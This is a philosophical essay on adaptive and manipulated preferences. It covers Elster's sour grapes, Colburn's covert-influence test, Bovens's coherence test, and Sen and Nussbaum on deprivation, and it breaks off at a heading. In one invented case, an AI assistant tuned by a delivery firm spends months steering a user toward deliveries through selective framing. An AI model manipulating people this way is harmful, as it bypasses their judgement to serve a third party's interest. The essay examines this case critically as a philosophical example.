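# Adaptive preferences, manipulation and the criteria for authentic preference

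## What it means for a preference to have authority

Adaptive preferences are preferences that have adjusted to what their holder can get or believes possible. The standard example is the fox in the fable, who stops wanting the grapes when he finds they are out of reach. Similarly, a person who has gone without some good for years may stop missing it and say she is content. Manipulated preferences are closely related. They arise when another person, a firm or a government sets out to change what someone wants by means that seem to bypass her judgement. In both cases the want is sincere, yet onlookers often feel that it should not count as much as sincere wants usually do.

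The modern debate dates from the early 1980s, when the political theorist Jon Elster asked utilitarians why a just society should be measured by the satisfaction of wants if people have already adjusted their wants to scarcity. Development economists, feminist philosophers and medical ethicists have since joined the debate, followed recently by people who study AI systems that advise and persuade. Outside influence alone cannot make a preference defective. Parents, friends, prices and advertisements shape nearly everything anyone wants, as Richard Pettigrew points out in the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026). Anyone who wants to discount some preferences therefore has to say which influences do damage and what they damage.

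### What a preference is

A preference ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as "subjective comparative evaluations". They are evaluations because they concern what is worth having or doing, whereas beliefs concern what is the case. They are subjective because they belong to someone, so "Ann prefers tea" does not imply that tea is better independently of anyone's point of view. They are comparative, whereas a person can want something without comparing it to anything else. Writers on autonomy often use the word more loosely to include desires and values, which is harmless for most purposes.

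Economists need a stricter concept of preference. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that in economics a preference is a total ranking that includes everything the person regards as relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. Preferring x to y is therefore different from believing that x is better for oneself. Hausman's example is Abigail, who would rather the Republicans regained the Senate although she is convinced, correctly, that the result will not affect her interests. A preference is also different from a choice. People sometimes choose y while preferring x because they wrongly believe that x is unavailable. Similarly, someone who stops taking a bus because it no longer runs has not revealed whether she would like it back.

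The standard formal theory gives little help with the origins of preferences. Its two best-known axioms are completeness (for any x and y, a person ranks one at least as high as the other) and transitivity (if she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, she ranks x at least as high as z). These axioms concern only how rankings fit together, so a preference can satisfy them whatever its history. Hausman observes that even a person who consistently sought out pain could meet them. Mainstream economists tend to treat the question of how preferences form as one for other disciplines.

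### Three kinds of authority

A preference has authority when others ought to respect, satisfy or count it. Preferences are supposed to matter in several areas; *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) lists morality, the personal good and political justice. There is no reason to expect a preference to have equal authority in all of them.

In an invented case, Mira lives in a town whose bus line has closed. The council can afford either to reopen the line or to pay for home deliveries, and it asks residents which they want. Mira says she would prefer the deliveries.

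The council might treat her answer as a sign of what would be good for her. Her answer would then have evidential authority, which some economists consider the main reason to attend to preferences. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that policy should respond to preferences chiefly because, in some circumstances, they are good evidence of what will benefit people, and that there is little reason to satisfy them when they are poor evidence. Preferences are often poor evidence because, as Hausman and McPherson (2009) note in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, they are not always self-interested, and even self-interested people may prefer what is worse for them because they believe something false.

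A rival view holds that a person's welfare consists in having their preferences satisfied, so preferences are not evidence of some further good. This view still faces the sorting problem, because hardly anyone thinks that satisfying just any preference makes its holder better off. Its defenders usually filter (or "launder") the preferences first, or replace them with the ones the person would have after calm, fully informed and error-free deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences raises a difficulty for each repair. If outsiders do the filtering, the charge of paternalism is hard to avoid, and there is no easy way to work out what a given person would want after ideal deliberation.

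A preference has consent authority when it gives others a reason to respect its holder's own choice. Mira alone may decide whether a driver comes into her kitchen to stock the fridge, though not how the council spends its budget. Without her agreement, the service would be a trespass. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, traces this power to the value of autonomy. On this view, if a person's say-so made no difference to what others were permitted to do with her body or belongings, she would not be the author of those parts of her life.

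Mira may also have a claim to be counted, which would require the council to include her answer in the tally whether or not it is good evidence of anything. Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, grounds this claim in equality, arguing that a democratic assembly publicly treats people as equals by giving each an equal say. On this view, a citizen has the claim even if what she wants isn't sensible. British electoral law goes a long way in this direction. Section 73 of the *Electoral Administration Act 2006* abolished any common-law rule that made a person legally incapable of voting because of their mental state, which did away with case law about "idiots" and "lunatics" dating back to at least the eighteenth century.

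Counting can also mean adding up satisfactions, as a utilitarian planner would, and in that sense the content of a preference seems to matter a good deal. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, holds that some preferences are perverse enough to forfeit any right to respect, and objects that a planner who looked only at quantities of utility could not distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging that person's sadism. Someone's preferences can count in one sense but not the other, since a sadist whose pleasures are left out of the planner's sum can still vote.

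### Losing one kind and keeping another

A preference can have evidential authority without consent authority, and coercion is the plainest example. A man with a gun at his back would rather hand over his wallet than keep it. His preference is excellent evidence of what is better for him in the circumstances, but it does not transfer ownership of the wallet.

Conversely, a preference can have authority without being a guide to what would protect the person's health. Doctors may not transfuse a competent Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood on religious grounds, even to save her life. The reason cannot only be that a forced transfusion would ruin her life by her own standards. Some Witnesses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes, believe only that they must refuse, and do not believe that a transfusion forced on them would damn them or breach their integrity.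 Forcing one on them would still be a clear violation.

The same entry describes a patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. His decision is too ill-informed to be autonomous, and it is poor evidence of what is good for him. Current practice still forbids the staff to operate on him by force. Equally confused consent would not have authorised the surgery, so refusals seem to have authority under weaker conditions than consent does. Showing that a preference is defective may therefore not be enough to justify ignoring it.

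Consent authority can also weaken without vanishing. Pettigrew imagines a host who offers a guest an ornament because she always wants others to have what they want. She is like that because her family punished her whenever she sought something for her own enjoyment. The preference is her own, she endorses it on reflection, and there is nothing wrong with generosity. Pettigrew still thinks the guest does wrong to take the ornament, though perhaps less wrong than if she had never offered it, and much less than if he had threatened her. Not everyone will share this intuition. Those who do should accept that a preference can have sound content and sincere endorsement but less than full authority, even though no one would propose taking away the host's vote.

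Small children's preferences have evidential authority and almost no other kind. When a six-year-old begs not to go back to a certain school, she is telling her parents something important about how she is doing there, but the decision is theirs.

### Autonomy and authenticity

Most accounts of what goes wrong with a preference rely on the idea of autonomy, or self-government, which means living by motives and values that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) contrasts such motives with the products of "manipulative or distorting external forces". This personal autonomy differs from Kant's moral autonomy, the capacity to give oneself the moral law. It also differs from freedom, which concerns whether a person can act on her desires rather than whether they are her own. A woman can be free to do what she wants and still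 lack autonomy because a hypnotist gave her those desires. A prisoner's desires can be his own even though he is unable to act on them.

Philosophers place two kinds of conditions on autonomy. Competence conditions require a person to think rationally, have self-control, and be free from disabling illness and systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions concern the person's relation to a particular desire. On Harry Frankfurt's influential proposal, for instance, a desire is one's own if one wants to be moved by it; other writers look at how the desire came about. A fully competent person can still have an inauthentic preference, which is why manipulation of healthy adults is worrying. The two kinds of conditions can be hard to separate, though. Self-deception counts against competence, but someone who has talked herself out of wanting grapes she can't reach may have failed either kind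 of condition.

Accounts of autonomous preference also divide into procedural and substantive. Procedural accounts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* also calls content-neutral, depend only on how a person formed or reflected on her preference, and place no limits on what she values. Substantive accounts add requirements about her values or circumstances. A person might, after careful thought and under no pressure, join a community whose leader will direct every part of her day. Her choice can be autonomous on a procedural account, but on some substantive accounts her life afterwards is not, because others now dictate her plans. Critics object that substantive accounts treat only ways of life the theorist approves of as autonomous. Defenders reply that procedural accounts leave out why people care about autonomy, and that a theory can include a few values without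 being partisan if reasonable people with many different outlooks could accept them.

How demanding the criteria for a preference's authority should be is partly a political question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy separates basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible person who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, a condition of full authenticity that perhaps nobody reaches. Basic autonomy has to include most adults, because equal political standing and protection from interference depend on it. A demanding theory of authentic preference may be right as an account of the ideal, but using it to decide whose choices to respect risks excluding most people.

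Enoch divides the value of autonomy differently, into sovereignty and non-alienation, which helps with the medical cases. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and non-alienation if it goes according to her own deep commitments. The two usually coincide, but a friend who hides a weak-willed smoker's cigarettes may bring the smoker's life closer to his commitments while overruling him. The confused patient's refusal seems to be a matter of sovereignty. Theories of authentic preference mostly concern non-alienation, and a person whose preference lacks it may still have the last word.

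### Paternalism

Paternalism is, roughly, overriding a competent person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for an act to be paternalistic: it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it is done without their consent, and it is done only because of a belief that it will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. A council that set Mira's answer aside because a bus would help more of her neighbours might treat her unfairly, but it would not meet the last condition, so it would not be treating her paternalistically.

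John Stuart Mill's example of a damaged bridge shows how soft and hard paternalism differ. A man is about to walk across, and nobody present speaks his language. A soft paternalist would stop him long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go on if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. In general, soft paternalism holds that paternalism can be justified only if the person did not choose the restricted action in a substantially voluntary way (Arneson 1998, *Paternalism*).

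Many liberals accept soft paternalism because it seems modest, but how modest it is depends on what counts as voluntary. If choices are involuntary only in cases like not knowing that a plank is broken, interventions will be rare and short. If a choice is also involuntary whenever the preference behind it has the wrong sort of history, a soft paternalist may interfere about as often as a hard one, while claiming each time not to override the person's real will. How much interference soft paternalism permits therefore depends largely on which histories disqualify a preference.

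### Six histories for one preference

Mira's preference for deliveries over the bus could have come about in many ways. Here are six, all invented like Mira herself.

(A) She compared the facts about the two schemes, thought about how she would use each, and settled on deliveries.

(B) After the line closed she came, without noticing the change, to think the town not worth visiting.

(C) After the line closed she missed the town, decided there was no point in missing it, and deliberately trained herself to enjoy staying at home.

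(D) Her family raised her never to expect to travel.

(E) For months, an AI assistant tuned by a delivery firm steered her by selective framing. It dwelt on late buses and wet bus stops, and seldom mentioned anything she might have enjoyed at her destination.

(F) The same assistant openly gave her accurate reasons for preferring deliveries, and she checked them.

In all six cases, Mira is a competent adult who means what she says, and the council clerk would record the same answer. B and C both begin with the closure and end with her content at home, but they differ in whether she knew what she was doing. E and F both involve the assistant and the firm, but differ in how the assistant went about it. D poses a separate difficulty because there may never have been a Mira who wanted the bus. In B, one could at least ask what the earlier Mira, who had not yet given up on the town, would have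 thought of the change.

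## The view that preferences formed behind one's back lack authority

If Mira came to think the town dull only because she could no longer get there, she resembles the fox in La Fontaine's version of the fable, who calls ripe grapes too green because he cannot reach them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster used this fox as the model for what he called adaptive preferences, and argued that such preferences threaten autonomy because they form without their holder's knowledge.

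### The fox and the utilitarian

Elster opens the title chapter of *Sour Grapes* by asking utilitarians why want satisfaction should be the measure of justice if the wants come from a process that pre-empts the choice. Suppose a planner gives the grapes to someone else. A utilitarian records no loss to the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was convinced that he would never get them. The planner can hardly justify excluding him by citing a preference that the exclusion produced. In an earlier version of the chapter, the 1982 essay *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, Elster puts the question to every variety of utilitarianism, whether act or rule, total or average.

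The philosopher Richard Holton, in a preface to the 2016 edition, finds two objections to utilitarianism here. The first is that it may give no guidance, because if people's wants adjusted completely to whatever they had, any policy would satisfy them. If Mira would prefer the bus if the council funded it and deliveries if it funded those instead, either choice would satisfy her. This problem arises only when adaptation is complete. When people adapt partially, a utilitarian can still ask which policy would satisfy them more. The second objection is an intuition that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them. Someone who identifies welfare with contentment may not share this intuition. La Fontaine ends his fable by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining.

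Holton also notes that the fable doesn't quite fit the theory. The fox is wrong about how the grapes taste, and a false belief is a defect whatever caused it. In a cleaner case, he would know that they were sweet but have stopped wanting them.

Elster attributes the change to a "drive", a blind causal mechanism that adjusts the fox's wants to fit the world. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thinks this happens non-consciously, as a reaction to cognitive dissonance, here the pain of wanting something out of reach. Psychologists have studied dissonance experimentally, but Elster's question to utilitarians arises as long as such a mechanism is possible.

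### What sour grapes is not

Many other processes change what people want, and Elster carefully distinguishes them from sour grapes. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, reconstructs Elster's classification and finds some faults in it.

Some preferences are counteradaptive, meaning that they move away from what a person can get. Elster's example is a man who wants to be in Paris whenever he is in London, and in London whenever he is in Paris. Mongin objects that only this man's location changes, not his options, since he can always take the next train. A better opposite to the fox who scorns the grapes he cannot reach is the person who thinks the grass is greener on the other side of the fence, because this person prefers that grass as a result of being fenced off from it.

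Learning can look like adaptation from outside. Mongin discusses a farmer who has worked in the city and returns to the countryside out of nostalgia. He may be well informed, having tried both lives, or he may be addicted to the one he grew up with. Elster distinguishes learning from sour grapes by asking whether the change in preference would reverse. Someone who has learned what city life is like does not unlearn it when her options change back, whereas the fox should want the grapes again once he can reach them.

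The council could in principle try this on Mira by reopening the bus line, though it would have to pay for the service. If she soon enjoyed her trips as much as ever, her low opinion of the town was probably sour grapes. If she went a few times and still preferred her own kitchen, the explanation would be less clear. Elster counts habit as irreversible too, so her preference may show only that she has got used to staying in. Sour grapes might also become habit after enough years.

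Precommitment changes a person's options but not their preferences. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows what he will want when he hears the sirens. A person can also try to change both, as in Mongin's case of a soldier who asks to go to the front. He removes the option of staying safe, and he may also hope that the fighting will make him braver. In addiction, using something strengthens the desire for it, whereas the fox's preference changes without his ever eating the grapes. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that Elster mostly regards these neighbouring phenomena as troubling, though not necessarily for the same reason as sour grapes.

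Elster does not object to character planning, or at least not for the same reason. A Stoic or a Buddhist who cannot have what he wants sets out to want something else. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, whom Elster quotes at the head of the chapter, remarks that the fox would be a good Buddhist if he had not lost his desire for the grapes through an illusion about them. Kolm thinks the fox should have exposed the illusion in his desire instead.

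Elster mentions symptoms that tend to distinguish sour grapes from character planning. People with sour grapes usually lower their opinion of what they cannot have, often adapting more than circumstances require. Character planners more often raise their opinion of what they have, and can stop once their wants match their possibilities. Mongin observes that ordinary utility theory has trouble expressing the difference between raising one option and lowering another. A ranking of home above town looks the same whether home has gone up or town has gone down, because the theory has no absolute zero from which to measure either.

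### The missing account of autonomy

These symptoms do not explain why the fox's preference should have less authority than the Stoic's. Elster argues that it has less because it is not autonomous. He compares autonomy in desires to judgement in beliefs. A rational belief must rest on the available evidence and be consistent with the person's other beliefs. Similarly, a good desire must meet some standard beyond consistency.

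Colburn looks for that standard but does not find it. Elster considers defining autonomous desires as those a person has deliberately chosen, acquired or modified, but rejects this and other definitions. He ends up treating autonomy as a "mere residual", which is whatever remains after removing the desires produced by bad mechanisms. Colburn replies that this is circular, because Elster needed autonomy to explain what is wrong with sour grapes, and this definition requires us to know which mechanisms are bad before we can say what autonomy is. An intuitive list of bad mechanisms might be good enough for cases that everyone agrees about, but it would not help with a new mechanism, such as an AI assistant that steers Mira by selective framing.

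Elster offers some formal tests of autonomy. One is to presume that a person is autonomous if her favourite option is not among those she can have, since she has evidently not adapted her wants to what is available. Another, which he proposes tentatively, is that a change in the available options should not by itself reverse a strict preference between two options. Mongin shows that these tests conflict in Elster's own example, the Industrial Revolution. Elster imagines people who come to want a fairer industrial society than the one they got. They pass the first test, but they fail the second because their ranking of the old society against the new one has reversed. Mongin also doubts that people before the Industrial Revolution could have ranked industrial societies at all. Standard utilitarianism needs much less information, because it compares only how satisfied people were with the old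 world and how satisfied they are with the new one.

Tore Sandven, in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), argues that people can adjust their desires to what is possible and still be autonomous and rational. He attributes Elster's contrary view to a defective conception of human experience.

### Three ways to tell the fox from the Stoic

Colburn finds three versions of the distinction between sour grapes and character planning in Elster's writing, and they classify cases differently. If the distinction were clear, one could perhaps work back from it to a definition of autonomy.

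In one place Elster calls sour grapes a "purely causal process" and contrasts it with character planning, which people carry out through conscious strategies. But conscious strategies have causes too. A Stoic's decision to reform his desires comes from his upbringing, his reading and the state of his brain, so unless character planners escape physical determinism, causation cannot distinguish them from the fox in the fable.

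Elster also says that sour grapes happens behind the person's back, which suggests that a preference lacks autonomy if it forms unconsciously. This criterion seems closer, but it rules out far too much. People do not usually decide to become hungry or sleepy, so nearly all eating and sleeping would be suspect.

The most promising version contrasts drives with "meta-preferences", or preferences about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. On this view, the Stoic reshapes his wants to suit a meta-preference, while a drive reshapes the fox's. Colburn gives counterexamples in both directions. A woman who is always hungry might consciously cultivate a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. This looks like a clear case of character planning, but an ordinary drive motivates it. Conversely, a meta-preference can be sour grapes. Colburn adapts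 a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife wants to have only obedient wishes, and supposes that she wants this because a chauvinistic society offers little to independent women. If her wish for obedience then suppresses her dislike of washing up, Elster would have to call the result character planning.

### Covert influence

Colburn's repair begins with a positive definition of autonomy, close to Joseph Raz's idea that autonomous people are part authors of their lives. To be autonomous is to decide for oneself what is valuable and to live by that decision. Deciding for oneself has two conditions.

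The endorsement condition requires that a person be disposed to judge certain things valuable if she reflected on what to pursue in life, but she need not actually reflect. Colburn imagines a gifted geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research without ever weighing the two careers against each other. She knew about the alternative and could have explained her choice if asked, so her behaviour shows tacit endorsement.

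Under the independence condition, a person's reflection, whether actual or hypothetical, must be free from factors that limit how far she decides for herself. This is too vague to settle anything, so Colburn proposes more specifically that covert influence always destroys independence. An influence is covert if it explains a person's preference only so long as she is unaware that it does. Hunger does not depend on covert influence, because a person can learn all about the physiology of appetite and still be hungry for the same reason. Colburn claims only that independence requires the absence of covert influence, not that this absence is enough for independence.

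His main example comes from Roger Crisp's 1987 article *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*. A New Jersey cinema flashed ice cream advertisements onto the screen during films, too briefly for anyone to notice, and reported a dramatic increase in sales during the intermissions. The story seems to derive from a 1957 experiment that turned out to be a hoax (Heath 2016, *How Advertisers Seduce Our Subconscious*). It is therefore no evidence that subliminal advertising works, but it still serves as a thought experiment.

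Crisp contrasts the cinema-goers with a shopper who reads about a clothes sale and buys a jacket. The advertisement helped to cause her desire, but she wants the jacket for its colour, style and material, and she decides whether she can afford it. The cinema-goers make no such decision. Crisp expects that if they were told about the trick, they would still have the craving but no longer accept it, because most people strongly desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. An actor's unconscious body language also manipulates an audience, but the audience has a good reason to put up with it. Crisp adds that people who say they lack this desire may be showing how thoroughly others have manipulated them, which makes his claim hard to refute.

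Colburn focuses more on what happens to the explanation of a preference once the person learns of it. A woman in the audience who doesn't know about the flashed frames thinks she wants an ice cream because ice cream is delicious, while an observer who knows about them would explain her desire quite differently. Once she knows, she may find independent reasons for wanting the ice cream, or she may come to see her desire as an unwanted craving. Either way, the frames no longer explain a sincerely held preference. In ordinary cases, by contrast, an observer's explanation includes the person's own. If a harpist says he practises because playing well is valuable, other people will say he practises because he believes this.

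Crisp thinks less exotic advertising works similarly. In one of his examples, a cosmetic called Pongo Peach sells because its advertisements link it to an unconscious desire for adventure, though the buyer says she wants to look good. An advertisement that openly told adventurous people to use Pongo Peach would be ridiculous, while one that offered them a mountain-climbing course might do quite well.

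The fox fails Colburn's test. He says he does not want the grapes because they are sour, but he could not go on saying so if he realised that he thinks them sour only because they are out of reach. The character planner passes because she knows that her limited options prompted the change. Colburn can therefore explain what is wrong with sour grapes without condemning every unconscious preference and without the circularity in Elster's account.

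The repair has limits. Suppose someone in the cinema learns about the flashed frames, still wants an ice cream, and does not care who planted the wish. The frames cause her desire whether or not she knows about them, so it is unclear that they ever influenced her covertly. Colburn's talk of sincerely held preferences suggests the reply that she now has only a craving and no longer judges that ice cream is worth having. This seems right, but it means that the test works best on preferences people hold for reasons. It catches La Fontaine's fox, who has a false belief about the grapes, but it is less clear that it catches the fox in Holton's cleaner case, who has merely lost his appetite and might cheerfully admit why.

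The verdict on a preference can also depend on which explanation of it one considers. Elster himself doubts that people can remake their characters at will, since some states cannot be reached by aiming at them directly. Holton's examples include Stendhal trying to be natural and the insomniac trying to fall asleep. A frustrated character planner might therefore ask an expert to change her preferences covertly. Colburn still counts this as character planning, because her decision to seek help was open. But the expert's techniques may work only while they are hidden from her, so a critic could also call the resulting preference covert.

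A more serious worry concerns people who give up their desires knowingly. Someone whose options have been cut drastically might deliberately try to extinguish every desire that makes her unhappy. David Zimmerman calls this self-abnegation, and doubts that Elster can distinguish it from healthy character planning. In *Making Do*, Zimmerman (2000) finds a similar problem in Harry Frankfurt's theory of free will, which seems to imply the late Stoic doctrine that people can free themselves by resigning themselves to necessity. On that doctrine, a prisoner could become free by learning to want nothing outside his cell. Colburn answers that character planning supports autonomy only if the planner would, on reflection, approve of the character she is aiming at. A prisoner who just wants the pain to stop may fail this condition, but a convinced Stoic would meet it. The idea of covert influence gives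 no reason to discount the Stoic's preferences, since he knows exactly what he is doing.

### Coherence as a rival test

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning differs from sour grapes in leaving a person with a coherent set of preferences. As Colburn explains it, the fox changes his mind about a token (these particular grapes) without reconsidering the type. He still likes ripe red grapes in general, so his contempt for these ripe red grapes does not fit his other preferences. A character planner who gives up on grapes typically also revises her reasons, changing her view of what makes a fruit worth having.

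The proposal is attractive in practice because an outsider could check for this kind of incoherence by asking someone about similar options, without having to discover how the preference arose. Zimmerman objects that the focus on content is misplaced and leads Bovens to overlook important variants of sour grapes. Colburn sets the proposal aside for the same reasons. Such a variant could arise if the fox's drive were more thorough and put him off all grapes, then all fruit. His preferences would fit together again, so he would pass Bovens's test because he had adapted more.

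The later paper *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) also focuses on reasons, as Bovens does, but looks at what changed them. It replies to Dale Dorsey, who argues that adaptation as such never explains what is wrong with a preference. The paper argues that an option's unavailability may properly affect a person's overall decision about what to pursue, but is the wrong sort of reason to change her assessment of the option's qualities or of how much those qualities matter. For example, someone with a long commute may rank fuel efficiency above an elegant interior when choosing a car. If the efficient model goes off the market, she may sensibly buy the elegant one. But her commute is as long as before, so she has no reason to decide that fuel efficiency matters less.

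This rule applies to the thorough fox as well as the ordinary one, since in both cases the height of the trellis has changed his view of what grapes are like. Applied strictly, it might also apply to some character planners. A Stoic who trains himself to care less about company because he has none is letting unavailability alter how much company matters to him. He would reply that he did it for peace of mind, but it is open to dispute whether that is the right sort of reason.

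### Mira's change of mind

In history B, Mira has come to think the town not worth visiting. Suppose she says that the market is shabby and the cafés are poor, but believes this only because the bus has gone. If she learned this, she could no longer give the shabby market as her reason. The closure has therefore influenced her covertly, and by Colburn's standard her preference for deliveries is not independent. But she might instead have stopped thinking about the town once she no longer passed through it, as people lose touch with a hobby. If someone pointed this out, she could agree and see nothing to correct. Her change would then have been unconscious but not covert, and Colburn's test would not count against it.

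Bovens would ask what else she likes. If she still enjoys markets and cafés whenever her sister drives her to another town, her low opinion of this one looks like sour grapes. If she no longer enjoys markets and cafés anywhere, she passes his test, although the closure may have affected her more deeply.

In history C, Mira deliberately trained herself to enjoy staying at home. She knows why she changed, so there is no covert influence. Whether her new preference is fully autonomous depends on what she thinks of the life she trained herself for. If she believes that a quiet life at home is a good one, she meets Colburn's endorsement condition. If she only wanted to stop feeling the loss of the bus line, her case is closer to self-abnegation, although that loss is small.

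Elster's question to utilitarians, however, applies to C as much as to B. In both histories Mira prefers deliveries because the council closed the line, so the council would be arguing in a circle if it cited her preference to show that the closure did her no wrong. If she knew what she was doing, the preference is more clearly her own, and the council has good reason to take her word for what suits her now. But to defend the closure, it would need another reason, such as the cost of running the buses.

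## The view that contentment with deprivation is poor evidence of well-being

Elster's fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, but people who have always been poor may have had no such earlier desire. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have written mainly about these people. Many of their examples are Indian women who had gone without enough food, medical care or safety for so long that they expected nothing else and seldom complained. Sen and Nussbaum think that such contentment, and the preferences that come with it, are often poor evidence that a life is going well. They are less interested in whether the preferences were autonomous.

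### From lost desires to lifelong habits

Elster relied on a hidden drive to explain the fox, but Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, needs little more than ordinary prudence to explain why people adapt to deprivation. People who are used to inequality may know of no alternative, or may have lost hope of one. They can then sensibly avoid disappointment by taking pleasure in small mercies and wanting only what seems feasible. A planner who measures happiness or satisfied desires will underestimate how badly off they are, because people can be cheerful and still be underfed and overworked.

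Sen therefore judges well-being by what people are able to do and be. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as reading, being well nourished, or appearing in public without shame. A capability is the ability to achieve a functioning. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the one who fasts has the capability to be well nourished. Functionings have no common unit, so someone has to weigh them against each other. Sen argues that functionings do not become worthless just because the people concerned have never discussed their value.

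Some writers had doubted whether the idea of personal welfare applies in a traditional society. They argued that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, will find the question unintelligible or answer it for her whole family. Sen replies that perceptions of personal welfare vary within these societies and can change quickly with politics or paid work. Illness and hunger are also bad for such a woman whether or not she is inclined to answer questions about them. And if she does not see her interests as separate from her family's, that helps keep an unequal household unequal.

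Sen uses bargaining theory to explain how that happens. A couple can both gain by cooperating, but they have to divide the gains. In John Nash's model, they choose the division that maximises the product of their two gains, each measured from what that person would have without cooperation. In an invented example, a couple have ten units of food to divide and would have none if they separated. If each cares only about their own share, the product is largest when each gets five. Now suppose the wife values every unit her husband eats as a quarter of a unit for herself. The product of their perceived gains is then largest when she gets three and a third units and he gets six and two-thirds. She still counts her gain as five units, because a quarter of his share makes up the difference. A survey of her satisfaction would show no change, although she is eating a third less.

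One could object that she really cares about her husband, so his dinner is a gain to her. Sen allows for this by distinguishing her success as an agent, which depends on whether she achieves her goals, from her well-being, which depends on how she herself is faring. Her goals may include feeding other people, so she can succeed as an agent even though her well-being has fallen.

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum compares Sen's cases with Elster's. Sen's also include people who never desired the thing they lack, but they are limited to things central to a human life. Nussbaum thinks Elster needs this limit too. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, a man five feet four inches tall gives up on professional basketball, and Nussbaum herself once hoped to be the best opera singer in the world. These people adjusted their desires to their circumstances without deliberate character planning,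 and most of them are probably better off for it. Elster's serfs, who did not aspire to political equality, adjusted in much the same way. They differ in what they stopped hoping for, so Nussbaum argues that Elster needs a theory of what people have a right to.

Colburn could answer that the short man knows exactly why he gave up basketball, so nothing covert has influenced him. But a poor villager may also know exactly why she expects so little. A test for covert influence would pass both, but Nussbaum wants to distinguish between them.

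### The widows near Calcutta

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. It is probably the survey that Lal and Seal (1949) published as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. By Nussbaum's account of Sen's figures, 45.6% of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen considers the more subjective of the two categories. Yet widows in India tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Sen concludes that people who quietly accept deprivation report less dissatisfaction, and that a utilitarian calculation legitimizes this distortion.

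If the widows were in worse health, then self-reports ranked the two groups in the wrong order. A planner who allocated doctors by number of complaints would have sent nearly all of them to the men. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats reported satisfaction as a measure of need.

However, the percentages do not show whose reports were wrong. Nussbaum notes that privileged people get used to being looked after and may feel unusually discontented when they lose the person who did it. Some of the gap may therefore come from widowers who missed their wives' care. The two groups may also have differed in age. Jensen's *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* reports that, much later, about 55% of women aged sixty and over were widows, while about 15% of men were widowers, partly because husbands were about six years older than their wives. Women would therefore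 tend to lose a spouse at a younger age, and many widows might be too young to have the ailments of an elderly widower.

It is also possible that the widows felt ill but did not tell the surveyors, in which case they had not adapted at all. Nussbaum notes that women in oppressive surroundings often say something quite different to people they trust. Even a sincere answer about one's health expresses a belief, not a preference, so the survey gives no direct information about what the widows wanted.

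Sen's figures on survival do not depend on survey answers. In the 1980s there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but 97 in the less developed countries and 93 in India. With the average African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. These figures are strong evidence of neglect, but they do not measure whether the neglected women were content. Sen's argument requires evidence of both neglect and contentment, and the survey is the weaker part of that evidence.

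### Vasanti, Jayamma and a village without clean water

Nussbaum adds cases of individual women, such as Vasanti, who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also that women had to put up with such things, and it did not occur to her that he was violating her rights. She eventually left and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

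Vasanti is a poor example of contentment, because she hated the violence all along. She was also terrified about how she would survive on her own, so her staying shows only that leaving looked worse. The biggest change was in her idea of what she could demand from other people. Her case is good evidence that someone can suffer an injustice without recognising it as one, but not that deprivation had altered what she wanted.

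Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln, comes closer. Her employers paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. Nussbaum reports that none of this struck her as wrong. But Nussbaum also says Jayamma did not waste energy on what she could not change, and a shrewd person with no prospect of better pay might behave the same way.

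The most persuasive case comes from a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, where Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Apparently they had not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy until a government programme set out to raise their awareness. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also washed more often and kept flies off their food, and Nussbaum says they would not choose to go back. Because the same women experienced life before and after the change, this case avoids the problem of comparing widows with widowers.

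Still, people usually approve of the outlook they hold, including one that a government has taught them. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, the women answered as if in chorus that they were cleaner now. Their agreement could reflect a shared experience or a well-learned lesson. Their approval counts as evidence mainly because we have independent reasons to think clean water is good for people.

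This case is Nussbaum's clearest example of changed attitudes, but a defender of preference satisfaction could also accept it without adopting Sen's approach. The women didn't know how unhealthy their conditions were, and most theories already allow for correcting preferences that rest on factual mistakes. Jayamma's case is harder to accommodate because she knew what her employers paid her, but it is unclear what she really felt.

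### Khader's definition

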